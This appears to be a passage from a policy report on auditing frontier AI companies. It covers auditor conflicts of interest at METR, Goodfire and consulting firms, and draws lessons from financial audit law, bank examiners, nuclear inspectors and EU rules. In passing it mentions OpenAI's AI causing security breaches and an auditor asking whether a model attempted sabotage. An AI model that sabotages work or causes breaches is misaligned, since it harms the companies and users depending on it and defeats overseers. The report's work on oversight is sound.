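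Bak-Coleman gives two examples that such a rule might catch. One co-author of Transluce's report on mental health had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety documentation for GPT-4o, one of the models the report evaluated. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Neither case shows that the findings were biased, but AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment doesn't cover either of them.

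A ban as long as *PNAS*'s four-year lookback period would exclude most of the small number of people who have trained a frontier model, because few of them left AI companies that long ago. Auditors need some of these people, because former staff know where a company's records are and which official procedures people ignore. One compromise is to follow the heart-disease guideline panel that Bak-Coleman describes, which lets experts with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. For a year or two, a former OpenAI researcher could similarly explain OpenAI's systems to the audit team but not decide the report's conclusions.

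Bans on owning shares are easier to justify, because an auditor doesn't need shares in a company to understand it. The ban should extend to close relatives. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then evaluates the company. No specific prompt on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this.

Someone also has to decide who has a conflict of interest. In its pilot with Transluce, OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for conflicts. This lets OpenAI exclude people with ties to a rival, but it has little reason to exclude people with ties to OpenAI itself. A third body could do the screening for both sides, possibly the same one that assigns the auditors.

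### How independent is METR?

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", in a statement that Gyges quotes. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees.

Gyges thinks this understates the problem. He argues that METR would probably have to stop auditing Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants, which generally treat having lived with or dated the people you audit as a conflict of interest. He also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, in the form of tokens he values in the millions of dollars. Its most recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders,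 Gyges says, are investors in Anthropic. He suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits he can't prove it.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier companies. The timing resolves the complaint about that investigation, but not the same concern about METR's later work at OpenAI. The investigator could avoid that problem by taking no part in the work.

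These objections differ in strength. An auditor can't test a model without using it, so providing free tokens for an audit is more like letting an inspector into a factory than giving a gift. But tokens for METR's other research are a benefit that a company could withdraw. The donations are a weaker concern because a donor two steps removed has no obvious way to influence a particular report. Friendships are the hardest problem because they may affect an auditor's judgement without the auditor noticing, and no payment model would change that.

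METR has published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence against the charge that METR simply protects the company. But nobody can tell whether an auditor with no friends at Anthropic would have been harsher. A second auditor from outside METR's social circle, working from the same evidence, would help settle this. Gyges suggests the simpler step of having METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

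AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. That is a fair reason to tolerate some ties between auditors and companies for now, and a reason to train auditors from elsewhere.

### Commercial evaluators

Large firms could bring in people from outside that community. Anthropic has engaged Accenture as an evaluator, and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. A firm with thousands of clients can lose one without much harm, so the threat of not being rehired should worry it less than it would a small nonprofit.

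Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm could meet that test and still earn large fees by helping clients install the AI company's models, so a harsh audit might hurt the firm's own sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude firms that have other significant business with frontier AI companies, though it doesn't define "significant". A charter could require a commercial auditor to publish its income from the audited company and from services built on that company's products, so that readers could judge its independence.

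Goodfire's position is more unusual. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire one of its four assessors.

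Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Refusing more than $5 billion suggests that its leaders care about something besides money. But OpenAI could make another offer, which gives Goodfire's owners a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, is one of those owners if it has kept the stake it bought in 2025. So Goodfire may face pressure both for and against OpenAI, and there is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

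Goodfire's staff could profit from a sale of their company to OpenAI even if they owned no OpenAI shares, so a ban on owning the audited company's shares wouldn't prevent this conflict of interest. A charter could forbid the audited company to discuss buying an auditor during an audit and for a year afterwards, and require both sides to disclose earlier talks. The conflict matters less while Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's own researchers, but it would matter a great deal if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings as independent proof that its models were safe.

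### What auditors owe in return

A company that gives an auditor deep access and gives up control of the auditor's conclusions can reasonably ask for competent work. *AB 1405* would have required auditors to follow generally accepted best practice, publish a description of their procedures and keep their audit documents for at least ten years. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and a framework for professional conduct, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Where no accepted practice exists, an auditor can at least publish its method, explain why it chose it, and decline work it isn't qualified to do. An organisation expert in deception by AI models, for instance, may know little about physical security. Formal accreditation could eventually test auditors' competence.

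Auditors should also disclose their interests before the work begins, while the company and the public can still object. The disclosure should cover recent jobs, consulting, current job talks, family shareholdings, donors' stakes and close friendships with the people under audit. It need not name the friends, since a statement such as "Two of our six staff have close friends on the team we are auditing" would tell readers enough and protect privacy.

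Finally, auditors should correct their mistakes. The bill would have forbidden only misrepresentations that an auditor knew to be false, not careless errors. If a charter protects honest findings even when they are wrong, the company needs assurance that the auditor will fix them. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to point out factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions.

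A company may present an unwelcome judgement as a factual error. An auditor can guard against this by publishing what changed in response to the company's feedback. Anthropic could veto METR's October review of its section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes, including some to wording, but did not change their conclusions. Auditors should also disclose corrections made after publication, giving the date, the original text, and whether the company asked for the change. An auditor that finds it was too harsh or too kind should say so as prominently as it made the original judgement.

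## What rights does the law give financial auditors?

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Like AI auditors, they depend on evidence that the company holds, but legislators have written many of financial auditors' rights into law. Once Anthropic's shares trade on an American exchange, as the company plans, its financial auditor will answer to independent directors. An executive who tries to bully that auditor into accepting false accounts will break federal law. METR has neither protection when it examines Anthropic's safety claims.

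### Access and explanations in Britain

The *Companies Act 2006*, Britain's main company statute, gives an auditor access "at all times" to a company's books, accounts and vouchers, in whatever form the company keeps them. The auditor may also require any officer or employee to provide information and explanations the auditor thinks necessary. The company therefore cannot choose which employees the auditor questions, whereas OpenAI approves the staff who may talk freely to Apollo Research.

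The power extends to British subsidiaries and their staff. If a subsidiary is overseas, the auditor can require the parent company to take all reasonable steps to get the information. Former employees must also answer questions about their time at the company. For example, an auditor can ask a finance manager who left in January why the company recorded a large sale in December. With a similar power, METR could have kept questioning Tomek Korbak about the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI dismissed him.

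Nobody has to give an auditor legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice. Prosecutors can't use what a person tells an auditor as evidence against that person in a criminal case, unless the charge is misleading the auditor or answering too slowly. This makes it safer for an employee to admit a mistake.

Under the Act's section on *Auditor's rights to information*, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a seriously misleading answer can go to prison for up to two years. Answering late without good reason is also an offence, but the maximum fine is only £1,000. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction, which is probably more useful against a large company.

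These penalties may do little in practice. ICAEW's *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors* (2021), an opinion article from the English accountants' institute, says that nobody has brought a successful case for misleading an auditor, even after recent scandals. It blames the light sentence, which is well below the seven-year maximum for shoplifting goods worth more than £200. The article overstates the limit on using people's statements when it calls it a "get out of jail free" card. Prosecutors can still use a lie to an auditor to prove the offence of lying to an auditor, but not to prove a fraud that carries a longer sentence.

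### How a British auditor leaves

A British company's managers can't on their own dismiss an auditor who asks unwelcome questions. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, only a shareholder vote or, in some cases, a court can remove an auditor before their term ends. Before the vote, the auditor can write a defence, which the company must send to every shareholder. If the company fails to send it, the auditor can have it read out at the meeting.

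The regulator, or shareholders with at least 5% of the votes or share capital, can ask a court to remove an auditor, but only at "public interest" companies, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. A difference of opinion about accounting or audit methods isn't a proper ground for removal. Shareholders can still vote an auditor out over such a disagreement, but they are the people the audit is meant to serve.

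Auditors also get a chance to respond if the company waits until their term ends and then proposes someone else. AI auditors have the most reason to fear this quiet kind of retaliation.

An auditor who leaves a public interest company for any reason must give the company a written statement explaining why, and a resignation doesn't take effect without one. The auditor sends a copy to the audit regulator at the same time. Within 14 days, the company must either send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts or ask a court for permission not to. The *Companies Act 2006* lets the court agree only if the auditor is using the statement to secure "needless publicity for defamatory matter". Unless the court agrees, the statement also goes to the public companies registry.

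If the auditor leaves partway through a term, the company usually has to give the regulator its own account of the reasons within 28 days, so the regulator can compare it with the auditor's. An auditor who resigns can also make the directors call a shareholders' meeting and can explain the resignation there. The meeting must take place within about seven weeks.

An AI company could copy most of this in a charter. Under such a charter, if OpenAI decided not to renew its arrangement with Transluce, each would publish its own account. The British rule requires the auditor to make a statement rather than just allowing it. This helps the auditor, because giving reasons looks less hostile when it is compulsory and gives the auditor's other clients less cause to worry.

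### Who is the auditor's boss in the United States?

American law concentrates on separating auditors from the executives whose figures they check. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, put each listed company's audit committee in charge of its auditor. The rules are in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act.

The audit committee consists of directors who take no consulting fees from the company and have no other affiliation with it. They appoint the auditor, set its pay, oversee its work and settle its disputes with management. The company must provide the money the committee considers appropriate. The auditor reports directly to the committee, and employees can send the committee anonymous complaints about accounting. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks these rules and doesn't correct the violation.

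This makes the auditor independent of the chief executive but not of the company, since the directors may also dislike bad news. It would still be an improvement for AI auditors, because a head of research who wanted to get rid of an auditor who had criticised his team's tests would have to persuade directors who didn't work for him.

Section 10A also requires auditors who find signs of an illegal act to inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. If the act materially affects the accounts, and management and the board fail to deal with it, the auditor may have to report formally to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy, it must give the SEC its report by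 the end of the next business day, whether or not it resigns.

Nobody, including the company, its shareholders and its business partners, can bring a private lawsuit against the audit firm for what it says in that report. This immunity applies only to these reports to the SEC.

### The ban on improper influence

Sarbanes-Oxley also forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) sets out the detailed rule, which covers people who knew or should have known that their conduct could have this result. It applies even if the auditor resists.

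The SEC's examples of possible violations include:

- offering the auditor a bribe, a future job or other contracts;
- threatening to cancel the audit if the auditor objects to the accounts;
- trying to have a partner taken off the audit for objecting;
- giving the auditor a misleading legal analysis;
- blackmail and physical threats.

Some commenters on the draft wanted to add subtler methods, such as putting the auditor under undue time pressure, sending information late, or never being available to talk. The SEC replied that these could also break the rule in some circumstances. A charter for AI auditors should treat deliberate delay the same way.

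The SEC accepts that companies replace auditors for many legitimate reasons, so it has to show that the company used the replacement, or the threat of it, to influence the audit. This is hard to prove if nobody put the threat in writing. The Sarbanes-Oxley section on improper influence allows only the SEC to enforce the ban in civil proceedings, so an auditor who feels threatened can't use it to sue the company.

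### What happens when a company refuses access

In Britain, a financial auditor who can't get necessary information must say so in the audit report, and knowingly or recklessly leaving that statement out is a crime, according to the text of the Act reproduced by Better Regulation. An AI auditor usually has to negotiate the right to make an equivalent statement.

For American listed companies, *AS 3105* sets out the auditor's options when evidence is missing. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee audit firms. If the gap in the evidence is limited, the auditor can give a **qualified opinion**, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of one matter. If the gap is too serious, the auditor issues a **disclaimer**, stating that it can't express an opinion. The auditor gives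 an **adverse opinion** only when it has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are wrong.

If the auditor of a company with $10 billion in assets can't check the value of a $300 million stake in a foreign business, a qualified opinion may be enough. If the company won't let the auditor confirm $6 billion in cash with its banks, the auditor should normally issue a disclaimer. The standard is stricter about limits the client imposes than about accidents such as lost records, presumably because a client that blocks the auditor may have something to hide.

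The PCAOB also regulates the wording of qualified opinions. A qualified opinion must use "except" or "exception", because "subject to" isn't forceful enough. It must also mention the possible errors in the accounts, not just the limit on the audit. Similarly, it would be better for an AI auditor to write "We can't say whether the model attempted sabotage in August, because the company refused to give us the logs" than "We did not receive the logs for August."

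A disclaimer is very damaging to a listed company. American securities law requires it to file audited accounts, and the SEC doesn't accept a disclaimer as an audit. A company that can't file audited accounts may lose its listing, and its lenders may be entitled to demand their money back.

Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York, was delisted within months of obstructing its auditor. In May 2011, the auditor, Deloitte's Chinese firm, went back to Longtop's banks to confirm how much money the company had. Deloitte described what followed in its resignation letter. Within hours, Longtop's officials stepped in to stop the checks. They told banks that Deloitte wasn't the company's auditor, seized documents, and threatened to keep Deloitte's staff from leaving unless they gave up their files. A few days later, Longtop's chairman admitted to Deloitte that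 some of the cash on the books was fake.

Deloitte resigned as Longtop's auditor on 22 May and warned that people should no longer rely on its earlier audit reports. The New York Stock Exchange had already halted trading in Longtop's shares, and it later delisted them. In December the SEC revoked the registration of the company's securities. Deloitte only had to withhold its signature, not force access to the records, because Longtop couldn't stay listed without a signed audit.

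AI auditors have no such power. A listed company needs a clean financial audit to sell shares, but no company needs a clean safety audit to release a model. If METR declared that it couldn't reach a conclusion about a model, the developer would be embarrassed but could still launch it the same day.

### How the PCAOB got into China

The PCAOB checks the auditors themselves. Under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 companies, and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, and they also test the firm's quality controls. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, an inspection doesn't cover all of a firm's audits or try to find every deficiency. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

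The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. A similar rule would suit a young profession such as AI auditing. It gives firms a strong reason to act quickly, though clients who hire a firm during that year don't know about the criticisms.

The PCAOB also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, China refused to give it full access to audit firms in the mainland and Hong Kong, so American investors relied on auditors whose work no American regulator could properly check. Chinese officials argued that the auditors' working papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed China's sovereignty. The SEC met the same obstacle in the Longtop case, when Deloitte's Chinese firm said that Chinese law prevented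 it from handing over the papers the SEC had asked for.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law aimed at this problem. If a foreign authority prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in the company's shares, on exchanges and over the counter. The company could return by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB had been able to inspect. A second ban would last at least five years.

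The PCAOB declared in December 2021 that it couldn't inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the SEC then listed more than 150 companies at risk. In August 2022 China signed an agreement with the PCAOB. It let inspectors choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the auditors' staff. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and on 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. Two weeks later, Congress cut the waiting period from three years to two, so the threat would take effect sooner if China blocked inspections again.

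The timing strongly suggests that the threat worked, since years of negotiation had produced much less. Congress had no power over the Chinese officials who were refusing access, but the penalty would have fallen on Chinese companies that wanted American investors' money, and China's government had good reason to protect them.

The inspections were worth the effort because they revealed serious deficiencies that nobody in the United States could have found while the inspectors were shut out. The PCAOB looked at eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and found such deficiencies in seven. The sample is small and the inspectors don't choose audits at random, so this doesn't mean that seven-eighths of Chinese audits were bad.

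### Which of these rights could an AI company promise?

A company can give an auditor anything it controls, including its records, its employees' time and a meeting with its directors. It can't create criminal offenses or bind people outside the company. Several of the rights in the table are only partly within a company's power to grant.

| Right | Law | Could a company promise it? |
|---|---|---|
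| Access to records at all times | UK | Yes |
| Explanations from current staff | UK | Yes |
| Explanations from former staff | UK | Partly. It can release them from confidentiality but can't make them answer |
| Limit on using staff's answers in criminal cases | UK | No, this needs a statute |
| Prison or fines for misleading the auditor | UK | No, though it can discipline its own staff |
| Published reasons when an auditor leaves | UK | Yes |
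| Independent directors who hire and pay the auditor | US | Yes |
| Direct reports to the board | US | Yes |
| Ban on improper influence | US | Partly. It can forbid the conduct, but legal penalties need a statute |
| Immunity from lawsuits over certain reports | US | Partly. It can give up its own claims but not other people's |
| Inspection of audit firms | US | Partly. It can hire only auditors who accept inspection, but can't give an inspector legal powers |
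| Delisting after refused inspections | US | No, this needs a statute |

A company could already promise most of the rights that help an auditor find things out. The law is needed mainly to punish violations and to protect auditors against people other than the company. A charter could therefore give an AI auditor nearly the same access as a British financial auditor, but a manager who lied to the AI auditor would risk only his job.

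The British access right would need some adaptation for AI companies. It covers "books, accounts and vouchers", a fairly clear category of records that companies have long kept in similar ways. An AI company's safety evidence includes chat messages, training logs and half-finished experiments. Staff may delete some of this within days, so a company that promises auditors access should also promise to keep the records.

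### Wirecard

Even strong rights don't guarantee a good audit. Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. German law, like British law, lets auditors inspect a company's records and demand explanations. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had these powers and approved its accounts year after year.

By 2020, Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts that a trustee managed for it in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard.

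While EY was auditing the 2019 accounts, the money was supposed to be at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing its balances were false. EY then refused to approve the accounts, as Wirecard announced on 18 June 2020. Four days later Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it. That defence has some merit, since people had forged evidence to mislead the auditor. But forged documents are a well-known danger, which is why auditors are supposed to contact banks themselves. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public interest clients.

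More legal rights probably would not have helped, because EY could have insisted on a direct answer from the bank years earlier. Tougher penalties for lying to auditors might not have stopped people who were already committing a huge fraud. The SEC's rule on improper influence covers outsiders who send an auditor false confirmations at an executive's direction, but the authorities can apply it only after somebody notices that the confirmations are false.

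AI auditors could easily make the same mistake. A company might claim that it trained no large models in secret last year and offer a spreadsheet of every training run as evidence. An auditor with full access could check the spreadsheet against the company's internal records and find that they agree, because the same people produced both. The auditor would do better to ask the cloud provider directly how much computing power the company used, and check whether the listed runs account for it. A charter could authorise the company's suppliers to answer such questions, but the auditor would still have to ask them.

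## What rights do inspectors and auditors have in banking, nuclear power and online platforms?

When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Charnock and colleagues also cite on-site inspectors in nuclear power, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing. Most of these inspectors are public officials, unlike financial auditors. In Europe, banks' technology suppliers and large online platforms must also admit private auditors, whose rights come from contracts or statutes.

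### Bank examiners

In the United States, a federal regulator called the Comptroller of the Currency appoints examiners for every national (federally chartered) bank. *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, a section of the U.S. Code whose core dates from 1864, lets an examiner investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The Comptroller decides how often examiners come. An examiner who comes to check mortgages and notices strange currency trades can investigate those too. METR, by contrast, has to stay within a single training run in the first phase of its alignment assessment at OpenAI.

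Examiners can also investigate a bank's affiliates, such as other companies with the same owner. If an affiliate refuses, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day and can lose its charter. A year of maximum fines would total about $1.8 million, which a large bank could easily afford, so losing its charter is a far greater threat. Other laws cover obstruction by the bank itself, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

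Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, partly because news of a weakness could cause a bank run. The Comptroller of the Currency may publish its report on a bank that hasn't followed its recommendations within 120 days, but must give the bank 90 days' notice first. AI auditors depend much more on publication, because they have no other way to punish a company that doesn't cooperate.

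Banks pay for these examinations. The law, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, lets the Comptroller charge them enough to cover its expenses. A bank can't negotiate the fee or pick its examiner, but it can change regulators by switching to another kind of charter. Compulsory fees do little for an inspector's independence if companies can still choose between inspectors. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and relied on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

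Even examiners with strong powers can act too late. Silicon Valley Bank had a California charter, so the Comptroller didn't examine it, but its regional Federal Reserve Bank could because it was a member of the Federal Reserve System. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

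The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, its examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings on various subjects, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had been preparing an enforcement agreement for months but hadn't finished it. Some staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

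The examiners had already seen the problem, so more access would not have helped much, but a deadline for acting on it might have. The findings were confidential, so investors couldn't press the bank to fix the problems. Publishing the findings might have started the run sooner, which is a good reason for secrecy in banking. AI companies have no depositors who could cause a collapse overnight, so there is less reason to keep an AI auditor's findings from the public.

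### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections* (2014) requires plants to let its inspectors examine records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. Once resident inspectors have passed the usual identity, security and radiation checks, they get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". A February 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American rules, has the same wording.

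The plant must also provide a rent-free office, with heating and cleaning, where nobody can watch or overhear the inspectors. The NRC suggests about 250 square feet (23 square metres) at a site with one reactor, and supplies its own furniture and communications equipment. Plant staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Under other NRC rules, inspectors can talk to workers in private, and plants may not punish employees who give inspectors information.

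An AI company could copy most of this cheaply. A private room would help an engineer talk to an auditor without colleagues noticing. Letting auditors bring their own equipment would put the company's secrets at more risk, but they could instead write their notes on a machine that stays in the office and that the company can't read.

The comparison with employees came from people who commented on the original rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it reworded its draft to emphasise that inspectors would get the same access as plant staff. The rule appeared in August 1979, and by October an inspector had questioned whether the procedures at Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin, complied. The NRC took the view that inspectors must have immediate, unescorted access except in certain areas. AI companies and their auditors should expect similar disputes over what "employee-like" means.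 The NRC could settle the dispute at Point Beach because it had written the rule and licensed the plant, but nobody has that role when OpenAI and an assessor disagree.

A nuclear plant that refuses access to inspectors risks losing its licence, without which it can't operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also impose fines of more than $300,000 a day for each violation. It publishes most inspection reports, apart from those on security. Like the Comptroller, the NRC charges the companies it oversees. It aims to recover almost its entire budget from them each year, apart from the cost of some excluded activities.

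Public inspectors still depend on the government in office. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a reduced inspection programme, partly in response to a presidential order. According to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this and related changes cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. Resident inspectors remain, but the NRC will do some inspections remotely when documents and interviews are enough. It says that plants have become safer since 2000 and that many inspections found very little.

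An NRC employee who was less comfortable with the cuts told CNN, while they were still a proposal, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Both could be right, since an inspection that rarely finds anything may still be worth doing if the rare finding is serious. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC also proposed reducing routine reporting and record-keeping. If plants keep fewer records, inspectors will have less to review, even with full access.

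### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which plants add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked out and eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water.

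An NRC task force concluded later that year that the damage was preventable. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that inspectors had known of several warning signs but hadn't realised how serious they were. The signs included acid deposits on the lid and rust that kept clogging filters. An AI auditor could similarly read a worrying transcript and miss its significance. A charter should therefore let the resident team bring in specialists at short notice.

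The NRC's inspector general found a different fault, concluding that the agency's staff had delayed the plant's shutdown largely to spare its owner the cost of closing early. In autumn 2001, the staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that the owner could check the nozzles, but they then let it run until mid-February. The owner had also given the NRC false information about the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million in a deal that deferred its prosecution.

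In this case the NRC had the power to shut the plant but hesitated because of the cost. An AI auditor doesn't decide whether to delay a launch, so it may find it easier to report bluntly that a model is unsafe. But someone at the company has to make that decision, and that person will feel the same pressure as the NRC's staff did.

### Is an invited auditor like a bank examiner?

Amodei's comparison is fair as a description of access, since METR can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment team sees. The nuclear rule is an even closer match, because the NRC required something close to "employee-like access" in 1979. METR's small team isn't unusual either, since two resident inspectors cover a whole nuclear plant. But regional specialists support those inspectors, and a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI company's models.

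The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR lacks their authority. An examiner whose request for records is refused can call the responsible manager to testify under oath, and the regulator can take action against the bank. If an AI company refuses to show METR its release records, METR can only tell readers about the refusal, if its contract allows, and the company can revoke its access, as Gyges objected.

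An examiner also reports to an official who can order changes, and the bank can't edit that report, whereas Anthropic edited METR's November assessment. But METR published its conclusions, which a bank examiner normally can't do. Readers of METR's report therefore know more about Anthropic's acceleration than depositors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, even though METR has much less power than an examiner.

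A law like the one Amodei now proposes could give invited auditors some of the authority they lack. Whether they would then resemble bank examiners would depend mostly on who chose them and what happened to a company that refused them access.

Until then, a company could adopt the banking rule on publication voluntarily. It could promise to let auditors publish any recommendation the company hasn't acted on within 120 days, along with the evidence for it, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. This would discourage the kind of delay that the Federal Reserve allowed at Silicon Valley Bank.

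### Audit rights in a contract

In the European Union, a bank can inspect its technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to write certain audit rights into their contracts with these suppliers. The law is meant to stop failures at the suppliers from disrupting the firms.

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses an AI company's model to screen payments for fraud, and this counts as a critical or important function. The contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints, and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They can visit the AI company's premises and copy relevant documents that are critical to the company's operations. The company must cooperate fully, and no other clause in the contract can limit these rights. If an inspection would affect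 other customers' rights, the bank and the company can agree on another form of assurance.

If the AI company refuses the auditor access, it has broken the contract. The bank can ask a court to order access or award damages, depending on the law governing the contract. DORA also requires contracts to let the bank end them after a significant breach. For critical functions, the bank must have an exit plan, and the AI company must keep the service running during a transition period. Without those two requirements, a bank that couldn't work without the model for a day would struggle to use its right to leave.

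Every EU bank has to demand the same rights for critical functions, so a supplier that refused them would lose all such work from EU banks. This gives even a small bank a strong position when it negotiates with a large AI company, although a supplier that earns €40 billion a year could afford to lose one customer that spends €2 million. Several banks can also share the cost of one audit, so the supplier does not have to host dozens of separate teams.

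In addition to relying on customers, the EU has its financial authorities directly oversee some of the largest suppliers, which they designate as critical. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A designated supplier that obstructs an investigation or inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, that is up to €1 million a day and about €180 million in total.

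These rights would only partly help an AI safety auditor. The auditor in Frankfurt could check how the company secures the fraud-screening service and handles its failures, but would have a weak claim to see how the company trains an unreleased model, because the bank doesn't use it. The rights also belong to the bank, so the auditor couldn't enforce them if the bank lost interest. And nobody has to publish the results. A charter could avoid the last two problems if the company signed a contract with each auditor that repeated the charter's promises and let the auditor publish.

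### Private auditors with a law behind them

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, auditors assess whether the company has met all its obligations under the Act and give a clear opinion.

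The company must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, orally or in writing. It may not hamper the audit or unduly influence it. Auditors have to keep the company's secrets, but confidentiality must not adversely affect the audit, according to the part of the Act reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Auditors can also expect access to staff and computer systems under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024).

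The company still chooses its auditor. The detailed rules on Eurlexa define an auditing organisation as one that the audited company "has contracted". This is close to how factories in Gujarat hired their pollution auditors before the experiment there, and it gives auditors the same incentive to be lenient. The Act reduces the problem somewhat by forbidding fees that depend on the result and limiting an auditor to ten years in a row with the same company. Auditors also can't sell the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after the audit.

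Publication works better here than in most AI audits. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, and may remove confidential information or details that would create security weaknesses. But it must send the full version to the regulators and explain what it removed, so they can check whether it removed material for those reasons or just to avoid embarrassment. An AI company could voluntarily do the same by sending unredacted reports to a government testing institute.

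If an auditor can't examine something or reach an opinion, the report must explain why. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify any it rejects. The European Commission expected the reports to help regulators and let the public compare companies.

Companies published the first reports in late November 2024, and many contained a negative overall opinion. A single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion can mean anything from one lapse to widespread failure. Readers have to check the findings on each obligation to tell the difference.

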